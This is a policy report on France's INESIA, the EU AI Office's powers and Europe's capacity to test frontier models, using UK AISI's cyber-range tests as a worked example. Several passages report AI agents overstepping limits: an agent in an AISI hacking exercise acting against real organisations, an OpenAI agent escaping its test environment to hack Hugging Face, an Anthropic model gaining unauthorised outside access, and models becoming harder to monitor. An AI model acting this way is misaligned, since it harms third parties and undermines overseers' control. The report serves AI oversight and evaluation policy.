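# France's INESIA and other national AI evaluation bodies in the EU: testing capacity and Europe's voice abroad

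## What testing an advanced AI model requires, and who does it in Europe

INESIA is France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. The French government created it in January 2025 to bring together public bodies that already worked on testing and securing AI. Other national bodies in the EU are also involved in this work, including the cybersecurity agencies of France (ANSSI) and Germany (BSI) and Spain's agency for the supervision of artificial intelligence (AESIA). Every member state must also name market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems sold or used in the country obey the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, rather than any national body, has the power to regulate the most capable models.

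The division of labour between Brussels and national bodies is awkward. National bodies might give Europe a testing ability that Brussels lacks, but they might also leave Europe presenting several technical positions abroad, since France and the EU hold separate seats in the international network of government AI institutes. Judging either possibility first requires knowing what it takes to test an advanced model.

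### Model evaluation, before and after release

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator sets a task with clear criteria for success, gives the model the tools it needs, and runs the task several times because the model may approach it differently each time. The evaluator then compares the model's score with those of human experts or older models.

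The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation founded in 2023, built one such test called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The average reflects progress made in the seven failed attempts, which the success count leaves out.

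That is a capability test, whereas a safeguard test measures whether people can trick a model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse. On one set of such attempts involving hacking, OpenAI found that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate doesn't measure how much damage could result from the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse. The evaluator also needs the capability test to measure that, preferably on a version of the model with the safeguards off.

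The timing of a test affects what an evaluator can examine and how the findings can be used. Before release, only the developer has the model, so an outside evaluator needs the developer's consent or a legal order to test it. The developer can still respond to the findings by strengthening safeguards, restricting who gets the model, or holding it back. After release, anyone with an account can run tests, but usually only on the public version with its safeguards on, and by then people are already using the model with whatever problems the tests find.

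Developers of open-weight models publish the model files for anyone to download. An evaluator can test these models and remove their safeguards without permission, but so can anyone else, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. It measured a narrower gap in 2026 but cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the most recent jumps. If they do, a pre-release test of a closed model also indicates what anyone may be able to download some months later.

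Little of this pre-release work happens inside the EU. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes external evaluation as an emerging best practice and acknowledges that most of the leading organisations doing it before release are based outside the EU.

### Evaluators, regulators and cybersecurity agencies

Three kinds of public body deal with advanced models, and people often run them together because all three "do AI security".

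Government bodies called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes test AI models and report what they find. Most have no power to regulate the models they study. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

The AI Office has compulsory powers over the models that the AI Act classes as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the most capable general models, whose providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks). National market surveillance authorities have compulsory powers too, but mainly over AI systems in use in their own country, such as a tool that sorts job applications, so even a strong authority may never examine a frontier model.

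The cybersecurity agencies ANSSI and the BSI protect networks at national level, as does Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and ENISA supports this work at EU level. These agencies care about advanced models because attackers will use them and defenders can too. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes how a centre run jointly by the NCSC and AISI's parent ministry tries out frontier models for defending government systems, while AISI measures how good the models are getting at cyber tasks in general. The centre's trials show whether a model is useful to a defender, but they may not show whether it is safe to release.

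Institutions can fit more than one of these categories. INESIA, for example, is an evaluator whose members include a cybersecurity agency. A body's resources are therefore a better guide to its ability to test models than its name.

### Five parts of testing capacity

Testing an advanced AI model requires skilled staff who can design hard enough tests, notice when a model has found a shortcut, and work out what a score means. Few people can do this, and AI companies want to hire them too. AISI has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and it recruited them on salaries below those in the private sector. HM Treasury added £120 million to the institute's funding in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The size of its technical staff and this extra funding are a fair yardstick for any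 European body that sets out to do the same job. AISI also has a head start in experience, having reported research on more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology.

**Access to the model.** Testers' access ranges from an ordinary customer account to a version of the model that is unreleased, lacks safeguards, or both. Companies increasingly offer their strongest hacking-capable models only to chosen organisations on set conditions, an arrangement called structured access. The European Commission complains that the criteria for choosing these organisations often lack transparency and that the decisions are often made outside Europe.

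**Computing and test environments.** To test hacking ability, evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attack realistic systems without touching real ones. This separation can fail. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. An evaluator without such a capable security team might not have noticed, so a body that wants to test dangerous models has to budget for one.

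**Classified knowledge.** To find out whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, an evaluator must know which steps are hard and which information is already easy to find. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, along with much of what they know about hostile hackers' methods. AISI has connections here that a university laboratory would struggle to match. It works with the national security community, according to a British minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), and a recent interim director had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to AISI. In the EU, national governments hold most of this knowledge, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Access to it is the most obvious advantage a national body could have over the AI Office.

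**Legal authority.** Evaluators differ in whether they can legally require access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, and they describe its way of working as under threat. The AI Office does have legal authority, since from August 2026 the Commission could request access to a model for evaluation and fine a provider that breaks the rules.

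These parts are poor substitutes for one another. A body that obtains a model by legal order still needs people who know how to test it. With enough money it can get computing time quickly, but building expertise takes longer, and security clearances cannot be bought.

### A worked example: AISI's hardest network

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test that drew on four of the five parts. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the institute built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of earlier ranges had planted a weak path for a model to find, but Zero Energy has no such path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether a model could find and use a way in by itself.

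Each model got network access, the goal of taking administrative control of the company's research systems, and no further guidance. AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the run counts, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the median times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
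|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The samples are small, but GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is very probably above 78%, since a model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty (0.78 to the twelfth power is roughly 0.05). The figure for GPT-6 Astra is slightly less reliable because it leaves out runs that did not finish.

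AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. AISI also judged that its results support rating both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own criteria. A model meets those criteria if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy result is mainly evidence on the second criterion.

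How far does the result carry over to a real company? AISI listed a good many reasons for caution:

- The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the scores do not describe what a member of the public could do with them.
- The range had automated protection on its machines but no defenders, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
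- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Most of these make the network easier to break into than a well-run real one. But Zero Energy also had none of the old systems and careless users that make many real networks easier to break into, and AISI noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' results. The configuration error is probably the most serious problem, because it bears directly on the claim that the models got through a hardened network. Only repeating the test with the error fixed would show how much it helped them.

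*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluation company Irregular, tested the model on real software and hardware instead of a simulated firm, and reported less one-sided results. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top class, "Elite". The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measure different things. But a government that had seen only one of them would have formed a different view of the model. This is a reason to want more than one competent evaluator, provided that they do not all run the same test.

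Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000. Zero Energy itself took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. Two models then beat it on the first attempt, although AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. Developing a good test is therefore much more expensive than running it, and the expense recurs because a testing body needs new ranges once models can beat the old ones.

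Testing also requires access to the model, which is scarce too. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve 15-hour runs do not fit into four days one after another, so the institute must have run several in parallel, in an environment prepared before the model arrived. OpenAI launched the model within days, and AISI published its findings about two weeks after the launch. An evaluator that waited for the public version would have started later and had to work with the safeguards in place.

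### Two tests for national bodies

With this in hand, the two questions about Europe can be put in a form that evidence can settle.

A national body adds capacity only if it runs tests that the AI Office cannot or does not run, and the results reach the AI Office. Good evidence that a body runs such tests would be a published evaluation of a named frontier model, access to a model before its release, or a test that relies on classified knowledge. A research programme, a budget line or a list of member organisations is weaker evidence, because each can exist for years without any frontier model being tested. If a French or German agency learns that a model is dangerous and does not tell the AI Office, the agency's own country is better informed, but the only European authority that can order the provider to act does not know about the danger.

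A national body splits Europe's voice if France and the EU take different positions, or if outsiders can deal with one to avoid the other. Having separate delegations doesn't prove either, and two delegations that sign the same text and defend the same methods may carry more weight than one. Evidence of a split would be a statement that one signed and the other refused to sign, or a developer or foreign government giving a national agency something it withheld from the Commission. In the second case, the motive matters but is hard to establish from outside. A company may go to a national cybersecurity agency first to keep the Commission at a distance, or simply because the agency has staff with security clearance and a secure room.

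The answers can also conflict. If an institute obtains a model months before the AI Office does, on terms it negotiated alone, Europe gains a test it would otherwise have missed, but the developer learns that it can get a hearing in Europe without dealing with Brussels.

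## The EU AI Office: its powers over advanced models and its means of testing them

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, a year after the rules began to apply. Most providers must keep technical documentation, and providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to a guide to enforcement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

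### The Commission's powers over models

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules and tells it to entrust the work to the AI Office. No French or German authority can open its own case against OpenAI for breaking them. Four other articles contain the main powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
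| 91 | Ask a provider for documents and other information | First requests on 24 August 2026 |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have experts do so, and demand access for that purpose | None |
| 93 | Tell a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

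The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it and delay parts of it. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or "digital omnibus", did not change any of these five articles.

The AI Office usually starts with informal "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission calls these its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. If a company ignores a formal request for information, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

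Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state.

In July, the European Commission defined "access" in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, which can include the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the computers that host it, and tools for inspecting or changing its internal state while it runs. It may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company can't watch how the evaluators work.

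It may also set minimum speeds and capacity. Without them, a provider could spoil parallel runs like AISI's just by giving slow access.

It is less clear whether these powers apply to a model before its release, when testing is most useful. The Act covers providers that place a model on the EU market, so a company that uses a model only internally can argue that the Act does not cover the model.

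Two provisions, however, suggest that the Commission can act before a model launches. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and that can happen well before launch. The July regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act. That power would be much weaker if the Commission could only use it after a launch, but nobody has tested this argument in court.

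### What the Act leaves to national authorities

National authorities deal mainly with AI systems, the products that companies build on models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes two kinds of authority. Notifying authorities approve the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale. Market surveillance authorities act after sale and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

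Governments have been slow to set these authorities up. Each member state had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points had entries for 8 of the 27. The omnibus then postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, partly because so many authorities were late. Much of the work the Act gives national authorities therefore hasn't started.

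The omnibus also moved supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office. If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Office alone now supervises that system. If a separate software firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the national authority still supervises the tool.

There are exceptions for critical infrastructure, the courts, police, border control, financial institutions, and products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Office is also responsible for AI systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU supervises centrally.

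The AI Office received investigative powers over the systems it supervises that the articles on models do not give it. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. Officials investigating a chatbot could therefore search the developer's Dublin office, but to investigate the underlying model they would have to rely on requests for information and access.

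Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which the omnibus didn't change, leaves member states' powers over national security intact and exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a commercial model that an army also uses. But an intelligence service that tests the model to learn what hostile hackers could do with it is working outside the Act and doesn't have to report to the AI Office. This is a serious gap because national governments hold so much of the relevant classified knowledge.

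### How national expertise can reach the AI Office

The most direct route is for the Commission to appoint a national body to carry out an evaluation. Article 92 allows it to use independent experts, and the July regulation lets it choose them from a standing list, from the Scientific Panel (independent experts who advise the Office) or through public procurement. The regulation's independence criteria cover an expert's ownership, management and personnel, which fits organisations as well as individuals, so a public institute could probably qualify.

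Those tests could be a problem for the institutes that developers trust most. The Commission must consider any contract between the expert and a provider over at least the previous 12 months. An institute's agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI to test models early might well count as such a contract. That wouldn't automatically rule the institute out, but the provider whose model is being evaluated could object. A government that owns shares in an AI company would face a similar question. There is no public sign that the Commission has appointed anyone yet.

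The Scientific Panel is a looser route. The Commission selects its members for their expertise, and they must be independent of every AI provider. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. According to the Future of Life Institute, a majority of the members must support an alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If a national institute found a dangerous capability, it could take the evidence to panel members, who would decide whether to act on it. The panel is operating, but no alert has become public.

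National authorities in the member states may also ask the panel for advice. Under the omnibus's simplified rules, any fee they pay now matches the rate the Commission pays.

Article 75, on mutual assistance, was originally more useful to national authorities than to the AI Office. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model it is built on, it can get that information from the Office. Article 88 also lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their work requires it.

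The omnibus in turn requires national authorities to assist the Office, for instance during inspections, and allows them to investigate in their own territory on its behalf. The Office may also appoint experts and whole investigative teams from these authorities, if they agree, and must share what it learns with the relevant authorities.

The power to appoint national teams looks well suited to a short-staffed regulator, but it has two limits. It covers the AI systems that the Office supervises, not models as such, although testing ChatGPT for compliance would involve a good deal of work on the underlying model. It also refers to "competent authorities", which in the Act means notifying and market surveillance authorities. A cybersecurity agency or an AI security institute doesn't qualify unless its government has given it one of those roles, though the Office might be able to bring it in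 as an outside expert.

The new rules also allow a national authority to report a suspected breach by one of these systems. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. That is a long time when a model can go from outside testing to launch within days.

Article 84 requires the Commission to designate "Union AI testing support structures", which have a more modest job than the European AISI their name suggests. The European Commission's *Article 84* text gives them technical tasks under the EU's general law on product checks and has them advise the Commission, the Board or national authorities on request. Under Recital 152, reproduced by Springlex, their purpose is to strengthen member states' capacity to enforce the rules on AI systems. The Commission could still ask such a structure for advice about a model, but there is no public sign that one has tested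 an advanced model.

Of the formal bodies, the AI Board has the most visible record. It held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and expects the next in early March. According to Uuk, the November agenda included industrial AI, AI literacy, self-driving vehicles, national experience with market surveillance and a review of technological developments. This coordination is useful, but it is quite different from comparing test results on a frontier model. If the Office needed to evaluate a model in January, it would presumably have to consult the Board in writing or call an extra meeting.

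The AI Office may also receive national institutes' findings through the companies that develop the models. Providers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. The European Commission notes in its cybersecurity action plan that providers must send the AI Office any outside evaluation reports they have, together with their own report on the model. If a signatory lets a national institute test its model and receives a report, the AI Office should therefore receive it too. This works only if the institute gives the developer a full report, which it may be unwilling to do if the findings draw on secret intelligence.

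### Staff, equipment and money

The AI Office's main strength is its legal authority, and its main weakness is staffing. In a written reply to a member of the European Parliament in mid-2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes her as adding that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If "most" refers to the safety unit, the Office had at least 20 or so technical people working on advanced models, compared with AISI's 100 or more. They also have to read providers' reports and prepare legal cases, which AISI's staff don't.

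McNeil (2026) reported in July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Not all the growth will go into testing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that 53 new posts were planned for work the omnibus would bring: supervising AI systems and running a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision.

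The AI Office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it hired 27 technology specialists in two early rounds, but also that it attracted some top technical people. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites a Politico report that in April 2026 officials inside the Office thought it had too few staff, and ranked too low in the EU hierarchy, to handle a major crisis.

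Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more staff and years of experience from competition cases, and the article calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". The omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the Office but explicitly leaves the budget procedure unchanged, so its funding still depends on annual negotiations.

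The AI Office's test equipment is harder to judge. Much of the computing needed to run a closed model belongs to the provider, and the July regulation lets the Commission demand enough of it. Realistic test networks are harder to obtain, as AISI's five months of work on Zero Energy showed.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, is preparing a secure testing platform with ENISA, possibly by upgrading one it already runs. The Commission planned to have it ready by the end of 2026. The platform is meant to help public bodies and infrastructure operators find out how AI can defend their networks. Participants bring their own access to models and pay their own costs. The action plan specifies that the platform is not for checking general-purpose models against the AI Act. If the Commission changed that rule, the platform's cyber ranges could be useful to the Office's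 evaluators.

The Office has also tried to buy expertise. In July 2025 it opened a €9 million tender in six lots, with bids due by 25 August (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society and democracy. Each of these pays for risk modelling, new evaluation tools, technical help with audits and continuing analysis. The sixth covers tests of how models behave as agents on long, open-ended tasks. The choice of topics is sensible, but the lots average only €1.5 million each, and HM Treasury's October addition to AISI's funding was more than ten times the whole tender. Little is public about who won or what they have delivered, so the tender shows what the Office wanted but is weaker evidence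 of what it can now do.

ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos. But for most classified knowledge, the Office depends on what national governments choose to share.

### How the Office has used its powers so far

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, while others hadn't because the Office had already been in close contact with them. The Office asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

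More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while a smaller group had to answer questions about safety. The copyright questions probably explain why Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) referred to dozens of companies in a headline about safety incidents.

Two of the summer's incidents soon became a test of the Act's reach. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models.

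In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The summary also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

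The Commission asked further questions in November. According to Uuk, who cites the news outlet Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The steps published so far all fall under Article 91 and ask companies to describe their own models and practices. The Commission has announced no evaluation under Article 92 and no formal demand for access to a model. It might have started one in confidence, and four months is not long for a new regulator.

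### Does the regulator need to test models itself?

A defender of the Office would reply that regulators seldom run the tests they rely on. Medicines regulators mostly judge trials that manufacturers paid for, and few people think this makes them unable to regulate medicines. The AI Act works similarly. Providers must evaluate their own models, the code brings in outside testers, and the Office reads the results and can fine a company that supplies misleading information. On this view, a few dozen technical staff could be enough, because their job is to find weak points in reports.

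The Office evidently read OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents closely enough to find them inadequate. In May, when the Office had no access to Mythos, its director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that its analysis of the model had shown significant capabilities. AISI's tests in April had also pointed to this. The Office could reach a sound conclusion from other people's work, although it couldn't check that work itself.

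The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because medicines regulators have long-established standards for what a trial must show and frontier AI has few. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose that these are choices. Article 91 is broad enough for the Office to ask about them, but somebody has to know which questions to ask, and people usually learn that by running evaluations.

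Several civil society groups made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. Because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, the groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, and to follow up information requests with evaluations where necessary.

Relying on outside evaluators is sound in principle, but it requires two things that Europe doesn't yet have. The first is enough strong evaluators within reach of EU law, since most of the leading ones are elsewhere. The Commission's planned EU evaluation capacity should help, but not before 2027. The second is a credible threat that the Office will sometimes check a result itself. It wouldn't have to test every model, but providers need to believe that it could test theirs.

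With its present staff, the Office could probably commission a few evaluations a year and understand the results. It is much less likely to be able to build and update its own tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control all at once. A national institute with its own test networks and security-cleared staff would be most useful for that work, provided the Commission appointed it or the institute chose to share its results.

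The Office still seems to be working out how such evaluations would run. In November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, a term that suggests evaluators working inside the developer. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams in the frontier labs. The July regulation already allows the Commission to demand the same access as a developer's own employees, so finding people to send would be harder than getting access.

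## France's INESIA: origin, structure and work

The AI Office can demand deep access to a model but has few people to use it. France is well placed to help because it has strong public laboratories and a security establishment with its own classified knowledge. INESIA brings four public bodies together, and a government dossier, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presents it as a first in Europe. That can only be true of the EU, because Britain's AISI is older.

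### From a think tank's note to an institute

The idea goes back at least to April 2023, when the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne published the note *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance*. The think tank argued that systems like ChatGPT could do so many different tasks that they might soon determine which companies were competitive. It presented investment in safe AI as a necessity for Europe and an opportunity for France.

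By the end of that year Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced AI safety institutes. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, a follow-up note from Institut Montaigne, said France was behind and proposed a plan in two steps. In 2024 the government would open an evaluation centre that pooled existing organisations. The centre would then prepare for the creation of a French AI authority, which would mainly assess the performance and risks of the most advanced AI and help AI companies manage those risks. INESIA looks a lot like the proposed evaluation centre, but France has not created the authority.

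In March 2024 the government's own AI Commission also called for a national capacity to evaluate AI. Two future members of INESIA took the first practical step that May. Inria, the national research institute for digital science, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, agreed to set up an "AI Evaluation" programme. LNE's *AI* (2024), the announcement of the deal, lists three aims:

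- research on security risks and on methods for evaluating general-purpose AI models;
- new tests, and test facilities for companies and public bodies, with priority for uses and systems that the AI Act covers;
- a regular international campaign to certify how well general-purpose models perform.

Two of the three aims were about general-purpose models, so the planners had the most capable systems in mind from the start. The third was especially ambitious, and there is no public sign that such a campaign has taken place.

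The government also had diplomatic reasons to create INESIA. In the same month, France and the EU each adopted the Seoul Declaration, an intergovernmental statement on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The government presented INESIA as a concrete step in line with the declaration, according to *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), published by Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education. The government also wanted France to play a full part in the international network of AI safety institutes.

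Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. The summit probably set the deadline. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, says in an Inria interview, *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), that the four members had already worked together on evaluation for more than a year, building on older agreements between Inria and each of the other three.

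The government created INESIA partly for economic reasons. Campus France quotes the economy ministry as wanting tools to guarantee AI's security so that the technology could develop and spread into sensitive fields such as medicine and education. Chappaz similarly said at the launch that the institute would help people use AI with confidence (InDiplomacy, 2025). That purpose gives INESIA good reason to study a hospital's diagnostic software as well as a model that can break into networks, and its programme covers both.

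### Who steers INESIA and who does the work

Two parts of the French government share the lead. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works under the prime minister and coordinates the ministries on security. The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) belongs to the economy ministry and looks after industrial policy. The actual work falls to four bodies:

| Member | What it is | Main contribution |
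|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | The national cybersecurity agency, attached to SGDSN | Knowledge of attacks, security guidance and certification |
| Inria | The national research institute for digital science | Research teams and leadership of the research programme |
| LNE | The national measurement and testing laboratory | Test methods and facilities |
| PEReN | The state's centre of expertise on digital regulation | Technical help for regulators, especially on platforms' algorithms |

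LNE has the longest record in testing. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in fields including language processing, image processing and robotics. This total isn't comparable with the 30 or so frontier systems AISI studied in its first two years. To evaluate speech recognition software, for example, a laboratory can play it recordings the developer has never had, compare the transcript with a human one and count the errors.

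The practices behind such a test also apply to frontier models: keeping the test data secret, defining success in advance and repeating the measurement. But most of the test materials can't be reused. A library of recordings, for example, doesn't help testers find out whether a model can take over a company's network. Much of LNE's experience also dates from before ChatGPT.

Inria and PEReN have experience studying systems from the outside, which is useful when a company won't cooperate. Since 2020, an Inria project called RegalIA has developed tools for working out, among other things, how platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. The project works with PEReN. Public authorities, including France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, have asked for its help. This experience prepares researchers well for testing a publicly available model through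 an ordinary account, but they would still need access from the developer to test one with its safeguards off.

Among INESIA's members, ANSSI does the work closest to AISI's on hacking, though most of what it publishes on AI is about protecting AI systems from attackers. It is the national authority on the cybersecurity of AI, and its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page lists recommendations for securing generative AI systems. Canada, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and others co-signed its guidance on AI risks, according to Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*. The guidance helps organisations defend against threats such as corrupted data and weak points among suppliers, but it is no substitute for a capability test.

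ANSSI may also prefer to have others do the testing. Nicolas Roche, the head of SGDSN, told the National Assembly's defence committee in November 2025 that ANSSI still sends its own teams to major incidents but increasingly certifies, trains and advises. He said its main job is to get others to act (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 16*, 2025).

ANSSI already certifies security products this way. Licensed laboratories run the tests, and ANSSI reviews their reports before issuing a certificate. If ANSSI applied the same system to advanced models, it would build few test networks itself, but France would gain several competent evaluators instead of one. Europe has few strong evaluators, so the AI Office might well find these more useful than another government team.

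### Work on ordinary AI systems

LNE lists three missions for INESIA: to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, to secure advanced models, and to support regulation. Le Voyer's account shows that the members understood these missions broadly. He argued that INESIA, unlike other countries' institutes, works within a regulatory framework, the AI Act, and therefore deals with the full range of AI systems the Act covers, including many that are neither generative nor especially advanced.

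This means measurements and test procedures for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These articles apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, but gives no number, so somebody has to decide what to measure, on which data, and how large an error is acceptable for a given use. LNE is well suited to that work, and a company or a regulator could use the result directly.

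This is valuable, but mainly to national authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems. The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models come mainly from Articles 53 and 55, which the AI Office enforces. A good method for testing recruitment software does little to help the Office decide whether a new model from Anthropic or OpenAI is safe enough. It does help with the systems that the omnibus moved to the Office, but those are a small part of the market.

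The omnibus delays the rules on high-risk systems, which also gives INESIA more time to prepare its methods. Its members could reasonably use some of that time on advanced models.

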